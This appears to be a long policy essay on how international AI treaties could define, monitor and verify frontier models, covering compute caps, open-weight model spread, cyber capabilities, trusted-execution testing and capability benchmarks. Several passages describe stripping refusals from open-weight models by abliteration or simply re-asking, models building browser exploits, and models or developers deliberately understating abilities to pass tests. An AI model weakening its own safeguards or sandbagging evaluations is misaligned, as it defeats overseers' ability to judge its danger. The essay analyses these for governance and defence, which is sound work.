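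How quickly others catch up depends on what the treaty caps. If it caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, a smaller developer has to wait until it can afford that much compute. With chips improving 49% a year, a developer with 1% of the necessary money would wait more than 11 years, unless it raised its budget. Models would keep improving in the meantime, because the cap doesn't stop progress in methods. To hold *capability* steady, governments would have to lower the cap about tenfold a year. The cost of reaching the permitted level would then fall about 15-fold a year, and the same developer would reach it in about 1.7 years.

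A cap on capability undermines the relative definition. Models normally drop out of the "most capable" group as better ones appear, which keeps the group small. A treaty that caps capability is meant to stop better ones from appearing, so every model that reaches the cap stays in the group. A rule for the most capable models then covers everyone who has reached a certain level, as an absolute rule would.

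Kumar and Manning's figures include a small example of this. The largest model they list for 2024 was no bigger than the largest from 2023, while other developers kept scaling up. They estimate that 31 new models in 2024 were within a factor of ten of that year's largest run, about twice as many as in later years, when they assume the largest run grows again. In the formula above, a cap on the largest run makes s shrink as total training compute grows. If the total kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the number of models near the cap would grow at the same rate. A real cap would probably reduce demand for training, so the number might grow more slowly.

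A frontier-connected threshold wouldn't help either. If the largest permitted run stays at 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set at one tenth of it stays at 10²⁵ FLOP and has the same problems as any other fixed threshold.

A cap would also remove one benefit of having leaders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers with the best models could use them to defend against weaker ones. Near a ceiling, the leaders' models are no longer better, though the leaders can still run more copies.

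Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much time governments would have. In one example, a follower is six months behind and keeps going when the leader stops. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, because at first about 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, and fewer of those are left to use as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

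If both countries pause, either could still cheat in secret, and cheating would produce results faster as they install more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years of an honest pause, the country that is behind could catch up by cheating in 5.7 months instead of 12, leaving the other side less time to detect the violation and respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, an agreement is worth its cost to both countries for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would be worthwhile for about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, it would never be worthwhile. These numbers come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts. But the underlying problem is real, because a pause in training doesn't by itself stop anyone from building data centres.

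The cap would last longer if progress in methods also slowed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this progress has mostly favoured large runs, so capabilities might eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. But it also suggests that developers with limited compute might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Another reason not to count on stagnation is Ho's observation in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

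Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Otherwise they would have to keep lowering the compute cap, and people would eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one, he thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable. MIRI's draft treaty combines a cap that officials can adjust with restrictions on research.

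Inspectors would find it harder to check limits on research than limits on chips. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. This might work for now, because few people can advance the frontier and a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. But governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified research programmes, and interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

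## What must be monitored once a dangerous capability has spread?

Under the absolute definition, inspectors have to watch different things depending on who already has a model above the threshold. By late 2026, no developer had announced a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. OpenAI had closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra, that could break into protected networks. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can turn software flaws into working attacks. A treaty against any of these capabilities would use an absolute definition, but the inspections would be very different.

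| Who has a model above the threshold | What inspectors have to watch | Who loses privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Large training runs | Developers and data-centre owners |
| A few developers | Training runs, stored weights and everything people do with the models | Developers and all their customers |
| Anyone who wants one | Post-training, and every machine that can run the model | Potentially anyone with a good computer |

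### Before anyone has a dangerous model

If no existing model is dangerous, someone would have to train the first one, which would probably take a large training run. Inspectors can then use much the same methods as for a relative rule. These methods require developers and data-centre owners to reveal some secrets, but nobody has to read what the public asks chatbots.

Once a model could cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive than controlling training alone. This is one reason MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop training early.

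Inspectors can't look only for new pre-training runs, though, because a treaty that counted only those would have missed the gains in GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai's notes on *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. Its cyber capability grew faster than the company expected, and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of its ability to develop attacks.

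### When a few developers have dangerous models

A limit on training does not stop people from misusing or stealing a dangerous model that already exists, so inspectors have to monitor its weights and its inference.

Scher and Thiergart consider this monitoring difficult because inspectors have to know about every running copy. One promising approach, in their view, is to use strong security to keep the weights in a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely.

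The size of a model's weights can make them harder to steal. If a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, its weights fill a terabyte, and copying them out of a data centre over a one-megabit-per-second connection takes about three months. The same connection can carry roughly 20,000 words of answers every second. A slow connection could therefore allow ordinary text use while delaying theft over the network, though guards would also have to stop people from walking out with a disk.

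If someone steals a copy of a model, inspectors will struggle to find it because running it takes so few chips. If the thief uses 128 chips out of 20 million, inspectors need about 470,000 random inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the thief's chips.

People can also gain unauthorised access to a model without stealing its weights. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted companies through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that the company later investigated how a group of users had gained unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. Anthropic can cut off that access, but someone who stole the weights could keep using the model indefinitely.

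Even if a model's weights stay where they are, inspectors need to know what people use the model for. Scher and Thiergart suggest software that classifies requests and answers, like the filters companies already use to catch abuse. Customers of closed models have already accepted some monitoring by the developer, but they may object if a foreign government has a say in it.

Armies and intelligence agencies would object most to monitoring. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that they will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even that. One of its schemes combines verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can run tests without revealing secrets. The paper concludes that governments can't verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after about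 five years of serious effort.

### When anyone can download the model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down an open-weight model, which stops many casual users from finding it. But people who already have a copy can keep it, change it and pass it on.

They can also get past its safeguards. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 with a technique called abliteration, which made it less likely to refuse harmful requests but left most of its ordinary abilities intact. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past its refusals just by asking again.

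Inspectors can still try to prevent people from making the model more dangerous. Large-scale post-training takes a lot of computing, so inspectors can look for it much as they look for pre-training. But this doesn't stop anyone from using what the model can already do, and weakening its refusals probably takes far less computing than teaching it new skills.

To prevent misuse, inspectors would have to monitor every machine that can run the model. That might mean small clusters in universities and companies for a large model, and would mean home computers for a small one. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

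Harack and colleagues find that mobile devices are the hardest to monitor, especially weapons that use AI. A data centre stays in one place and inspectors can install equipment in it, but an army won't let a rival examine the software in its drones. They expect only limited verification of rules about AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of serious effort.

### Cheap to run is different from cheap to train

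A threshold for training compute doesn't account for the falling cost of inference, which determines who can afford to use a model and how much they can use it. Training compute, which determines who can make a model, has also been falling.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of running models of similar ability. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, someone with $1,000 could attempt 80 tasks with the first model or about 3,600 with the second. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, at $15.17 and $6.12. (These are estimates from the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies.)

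DeepSeek V4-Pro may still have been expensive to train, but a criminal who downloads a model pays nothing towards its training. Cheap inference therefore matters most after a model has spread, because it lets people with little money attempt an attack many times.

### How long a capability takes to spread

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a new open-weight model, finding an older closed model with similar scores, and counting the months between their release dates. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was about three months.

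AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag in AISI's tests had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber capabilities. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

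Estimates for GLM-5.3, released in August, also differ. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an American government estimate that it was about four months behind on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's higher estimate. This disagreement makes it hard to tell whether the lag is still shrinking. For cyber capabilities, it seems to be about six months, give or take two.

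These figures could be too low. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for as easily, and found that the public tests understated the lag by almost a factor of two. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are. AISI also says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

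Measuring the lag by release dates may also understate the time between the first model with a capability and the first downloadable one, because developers can have a finished model for weeks or months before they release it. A longer gap would give a government with early access to closed models more time to prepare.

It takes longer for a capability to reach consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding by Somala and Emberson that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, a capability that first appeared in a closed model in September 2026 could be running on home computers by September 2027. However, the finding is about general performance, and a small model that does well on short questions may still fail at a long, complicated attack.

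### Dangerous capabilities in open-weight models

General scores are a weak guide to danger, because a model can improve much faster at some things than at others. Among specific dangers, we have good evidence about hacking but much less about biology.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that both were better at turning flaws into attacks.

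Anthropic then ran its own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but four months after AISI tested it, anyone could download a model that did almost as well on this test. In another session, researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer.

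Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to emphasise the dangers of open-weight models, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. It didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical set, so the best closed models were still well ahead.

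Whether a dangerous cyber capability has already spread therefore depends on the threshold. Open-weight models can already develop working attacks on major browsers, but there is no good evidence that any of them has reached OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI concluded by 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess, since AISI warns that past lags may not predict how soon open-weight models will match a sudden jump in capability.

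The most direct comparison in biology is from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower than OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and fixing failed experiments. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

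That looks like almost no lag, but this was a single test of knowledge, and the closed models have had more than a year to improve since. AISI cautions against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities, so the half-year lag may not apply to biology.

Anthropic has also tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence work and weapons development. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that these models were behind the best closed models but often still capable enough to cause concern. It expects models well short of the frontier to have military uses. A rule for only the most capable models would not cover those uses.

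### A treaty aimed at superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty sets a very high threshold for danger. It defines a superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No existing model qualifies, so inspectors would only have to prevent someone from training one. The draft nevertheless limits training runs to a size far below that of the largest ones.

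| What the draft covers | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including further training of models older than the treaty | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| A group of connected chips | The equivalent of 16 H100s | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

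MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. It chose a training compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP instead because it doesn't expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods and wanted a margin for better methods. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times that limit, and Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit.

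The post-training limit deals with older models. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. MIRI accepts that governments can't stop people from using these published models, but thinks governments can stop people from improving them substantially.

The chip limit makes the training limits harder to evade. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could pass the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level, even at an optimistic speed. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the limit would affect few individuals, but it would affect some universities. MIRI estimates that a well-funded university lab has a cluster of about this size.

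Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report the code, data and expected computing. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. They could examine the data on site but not take it away. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. Governments would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities, and would update their registers every 90 days. If inspectors couldn't verify what a facility's chips were doing, it would have to shut down.

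The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise soon make its chip limit too high. A single invention could suddenly reduce the computing needed by a large amount. MIRI cites an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on distributed training and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still develop narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. To help enforce the restrictions, the treaty's technical body would keep a list of approved training methods. If inspectors found an unlisted method in a monitored run, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

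### Objections to the draft

MIRI acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the treaty doesn't have enough political support today. It also discusses the objection that governments would gain powers to centralise computing and track researchers, and could abuse them. It answers that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who doubts that will see a guaranteed loss of freedom in exchange for protection from something that might never happen.

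Finding the chips is probably the hardest practical problem. MIRI thinks sites with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, isn't sure about 1,000, and expects serious difficulty below 100. Governments can demand declarations, check sales records and interview technicians, but one that wanted to cheat could sabotage its own search. The draft would then rely on foreign intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections, which may not be enough to find a few dozen chips in a basement.

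MIRI could raise the chip limit to make inspection easier, but people could then do larger training runs in secret. Because the threshold for danger is high, inspectors can ignore ordinary use of existing models. But they still have to look for clusters far smaller than any leading developer's, because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need after several years of better methods.

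The draft treaty also does little about dangers that have already spread. Someone with a copy of GLM-5.3 could keep using it to attack software, and the treaty would only limit how much they could improve it. A government worried mainly about hacking would have to add other rules or improve its defences.

### Monitor more, or prepare in time

Governments can extend monitoring to smaller machines once a dangerous capability spreads, or use the time before it spreads to make it less harmful.

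Extending monitoring to smaller hardware works best if it stops before it reaches home computers. Harack and colleagues already assume that inspectors have to cover small data centres, because developers may be able to divide a training run among many sites with little loss of efficiency. The methods they propose would still be useful there, since small data centres could use the same verification hardware as large ones, but they wouldn't help much with a graphics card in someone's home. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so there is no large gap between the two at which inspectors could safely stop.

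A country can build defences without inspecting anyone. A hospital that repairs a flaw is protected from everyone who might have exploited it, including people with models that no inspector knew about. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, provided they have access to the best closed models. Project Glasswing works on this principle, and OpenAI has also given vetted security professionals limited access to a specialised model.

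Whether half a year is enough depends on how fast the defences reach the people who need them:

time at risk = time to deploy the defence − time before attackers get the capability

If a capability reaches attackers after six months and hospitals take 14 months to repair the relevant flaws, the hospitals will be at risk for eight months. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing and gave selected security partners access. A two-week delay would shorten the hospitals' period of risk only to seven and a half months. Repairing the flaws within five months would eliminate it.

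The time before attackers get a capability can be shorter or longer than the lag between release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes that lag from the time people take to switch models and the time needed to put protection in place. An attacker with access to a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one, while another may need months after the new model's release to learn how to use it. Anyone who recommends withholding a model should therefore be able to say which attackers this would delay and what defenders would do in the meantime.

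Fixes can also help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and that code reveals where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to develop working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. Shortening the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it would help defenders, whatever governments agree about training.

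MIRI argues that defences won't be sufficient in general. Some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. The argument seems right about superintelligence, since nobody knows what a defence against it would look like, and it is a good reason not to rely on defences alone in biology. It is less persuasive for hacking with models like GLM-5.3, because people already have the weights, and monitoring every computer that could run them would probably be harder than fixing the software that hackers target.

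## Can inspectors establish what a model can do, or which is the most capable?

Inspectors who count chips learn about a model's abilities only indirectly. Both definitions of frontier AI depend on what models can do, so governments might prefer to test each other's models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that such testing could calm a race between two countries, because each could see that the other's models were improving only as fast as the agreement allowed.

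Proving that a model has an ability is much easier than proving that it lacks one. A single break-in to a protected test network shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that fails a hundred times might still succeed with better tools or a better prompt. This complicates an absolute rule, because a government that wants to keep a model has to show that the model falls below the threshold.

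### Testing the right model without revealing secrets

Scher and Thiergart set three requirements for a test whose results a rival government could believe. Inspectors must test the right model, the test must not leak either side's secrets, and it must measure what matters.

The right model to test is usually the one the other country uses, or the one produced by a declared training run. A government that wants to hide its progress could submit a weaker one. The developer's main secret is the model's weights. Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train its next model on the answers.

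A trusted execution environment (TEE) could help with the first two requirements. It is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or change. A test might go like this:

1. Both governments read and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The developer loads the weights in encrypted form, and the inspectors do the same with their questions.
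3. The chip runs the approved program and releases only the results.
4. The chip also calculates a hash of the weights and the code that runs them. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one digit of the original.
5. The chip signs the hash with a private key stored inside it, which shows inspectors that the hash came from that chip.
6. The chips that run the model in everyday use produce hashes in the same way, and inspectors compare them with the one from the test.

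If the hashes differ, the models are different, and the developer may have had a weaker model tested instead. Inspectors could also link the model to its training run by repeating parts of the run and checking that the final weights have the right hash.

Hashes are too strict in that a trivial fix changes the hash just as much as a new model would, and developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a secure record of every change, like the version histories that programmers keep. A treaty could then limit how much a model may change before it needs another test.

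Securing the chip against its owner is harder, because the owner may be a government with plenty of money, time and physical access to the chip. If its engineers extracted the private key, they could sign the hash of the approved model while running a different one. They might also be able to steal the inspectors' questions. Nvidia doesn't design its version of the technology, Confidential Computing, to resist advanced physical attacks, and AI chips haven't had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security.

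In late 2024, Confidential Computing also worked on only one H100 at a time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights would need at least 13. Scher and Thiergart estimated then that a working proof that the tested and deployed models are the same would take one to four years to develop. If existing chips have unfixable flaws, governments might have to wait several years for new ones. MIRI's 2026 summary still describes even minimal versions as probably coming soon.

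Governments could rely less on technology if they gave inspectors more access. Inspectors could watch the developer's staff run the tests, though they might see secrets or be shown the wrong model. If a model is on sale, inspectors could buy access and repeat the official tests. A large difference in the scores would suggest that the developer had changed the model. Scher and Thiergart also imagine an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both governments build and trust, which would experiment on a model and report only its conclusions.

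With good enough hardware, the developer would have to take part in the test, but the results would be reliable even if it were dishonest. Outside testing today depends much more on the developer's honesty. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5, it asked the company to complete a checklist about the model and the tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Relying on such answers is reasonable for a tester that the company invited in, but a rival government would hardly accept them as assurance.

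### Measuring what matters

Even a perfectly secure test is useless if it measures the wrong thing. Scher and Thiergart regard securing tests as a set of fairly narrow technical problems, but think that making them effective will take a long scientific effort. A model or its developer may deliberately understate the model's abilities, so a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Testers can miss abilities even when everyone is honest. They may run out of time or money, or not know a technique that users will discover later. Some dangers have no test, and others depend on how a model interacts with the world after release. Testers may also need to train the model further or study its internals, which is difficult inside a TEE if both governments must approve every program first.

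Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. To tell the best models apart, METR needs tasks that take skilled people several days, and people willing to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

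Those timings are a weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the time horizon's growth rate was reliable but its level was not. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than typical by about as much as people ordinarily differ, the results could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A treaty could therefore use this measure to check whether progress had slowed, but not to enforce a limit of, say, 40 hours.

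Some important abilities cannot be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks matter because AI research involves a lot of judgement, such as choosing what to study next. But their scores depend on human judges' opinions, and rival governments would probably want different judges.

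Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than METR's results suggest, because real work is messier. If he is right, a threshold based on test scores could cover models that are less useful, and perhaps less dangerous, than their scores indicate.

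### A common measure for ranking models

To apply the relative definition, inspectors only have to compare models with each other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test scores can roughly rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. One extra point might represent a trivial improvement or an enormous one. A rough ranking is enough for a rule about the top five models, but not for one that covers every model "close to" the leader.

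Even the ranking of models can depend on how people run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running it. In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that the developer built for its own model. OpenAI's features keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

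The table compares standard scores with the highest available scores. The standard scores for the two November models come from Zvi Mowshowitz's posts *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and their highest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
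| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra in the standard setup, but its highest score was lower than Astra's, so this test can't establish which model is more capable.

Something similar happened in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every move, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then ran its model with its own settings and announced that the model had won. ARC Prize replied that it avoids such settings to keep comparisons fair. The amount of reasoning also affects scores. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% on the "low" setting to 62.7% on the highest.

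ARC Prize says the two setups answer different questions, and the two definitions also call for different setups. Under an absolute rule, inspectors should care most about the adapted score, since an attacker would use whatever works best. A ranking requires equal conditions, but these can handicap a model built to work with particular tools. Governments would have to agree on a setup in advance, and they would argue about it, because a government facing a treaty on the most capable models would prefer the setup in which its own models did badly. A company launching a product wants a high score instead, and OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* gave 99.9%.

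Tests also become less useful for ranking models as scores approach the maximum. Between July and September, the best score in ARC Prize's results rose from 7.8% to almost 100%, and by November the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within three points of each other. A test named in a treaty might no longer separate the leading models by the time the treaty came into force.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that might last longer. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

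log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

A lower figure means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and that models began regularly solving long-standing mathematical problems at around 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% at 0.76.

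This measure doesn't require anyone to time human experts, and inspectors could calculate it inside a TEE on text the developer had never seen. But different companies' figures aren't directly comparable, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −100 for each. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.8. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead. Differences in training data would be harder to correct for, since a model trained on more code will probably predict code better.

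A larger problem is that perplexity ignores post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki accepts that the measure misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity might work as one of several measures, but a ranking based on it alone would be badly wrong.

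### Models that nobody outside has seen

A ranking is also wrong if it leaves out the best model. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the data covered three internal models better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these models finished training between July and October. A ranking of public models that October would have left out all three.

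They would also have misjudged the speed of progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had hardly sped up, apart from one jump. METR, which included the internal models, estimated that the company's test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

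Anthropic invited METR and gave it unusual access, but then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main points. Two governments could send a third party into each other's laboratories on similar terms, but both would have to trust it much more than most governments trust any international inspector.

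A government might not declare its best model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for signs of an undeclared model, such as unexplained economic or military gains, and that spies, leaks and whistleblowers might reveal a secret project. They warn that two important uses, cyber operations and AI development, would be hard to notice from outside. The second is plausible, since Anthropic was already using its unreleased models for AI development.

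The chip inspections described earlier would help inspectors identify which models to test. If inspectors know about every large training run, they know roughly which models should exist and can ask to test each one. A government that reported an enormous run but submitted no model from it would need to explain why. Capability tests would work best alongside compute monitoring, because without monitoring inspectors can't know whether their list of models is complete.

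### Comparing a new model with a safe one

Inspectors can sometimes judge whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with another model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a method called relative capability assessment, in which a developer compares a new model with one already judged safe. If the new model is no more capable, it should be safe too. The comparison requires knowing that the older model is below the danger threshold, but not exactly where that threshold lies. Despite its name, the method serves the absolute definition, because it tests whether a model is below a fixed level of danger. Under the relative definition, inspectors would compare the new model with the most capable current model, which may itself be dangerous.

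A developer can also show that its model is about as capable as another model that is safe because of its safeguards, and then apply the same safeguards. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because users could remove the safeguards.

In a treaty, a downloadable model that both governments consider safe would make a good reference, because each side could run it in any setup without revealing secrets. The Frontier Model Forum says this kind of assessment is usually enough for models behind the frontier, so inspectors could clear most models with little effort and spend their time on the rest.

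Comparing a new model with a safe one can show that the new model is safe, but not that it is dangerous. A more capable model may still be harmless, so testers have to look more closely, for instance by testing whether it helps novices past the steps that usually stop an attacker. They also need to compare the models in each dangerous field, because a model such as GLM-5.3 can trail the leaders overall and still come close to them in hacking. A new ability, such as operating a computer, might not affect scores on older tests.

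Small increases can also add up. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a modest improvement may be acceptable without deeper testing if the model is far from any worrying threshold. But if each model may score two points more than the last one approved, the tenth could score 18 points more than the first. Inspectors can prevent this by comparing every new model with the original reference.

### Which mistake is worse?

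Any test will sometimes miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Suppose ten of 200 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. It would catch nine dangerous models, miss one, and flag 19 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the flagged models would be harmless, even though the test is fairly good.

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may prefer to examine too many models, because overlooking a harmful capability is worse than doing an unnecessary test. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, L the harm from missing a dangerous model, and C the cost of covering a harmless one. It makes sense to cover the model when:

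p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is 99 times C, a regulator should cover any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. This threshold depends on what happens to covered models. Another week of testing does little harm, but a ban could permanently deprive people of a useful and harmless model. A treaty could reduce this harm by first requiring further tests of models with high scores, and banning only those that do badly in the further tests.

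Under a relative rule, many measurement errors don't matter. If the rule covers the ten most capable models, inspectors can confuse the first with the second and the list will still cover the same models. Including the eleventh instead of the tenth matters little, because the two are probably similar. The serious mistake is to leave out a leading model because nobody knew about it, and a better test can't prevent that.

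### What a rival government could confirm today

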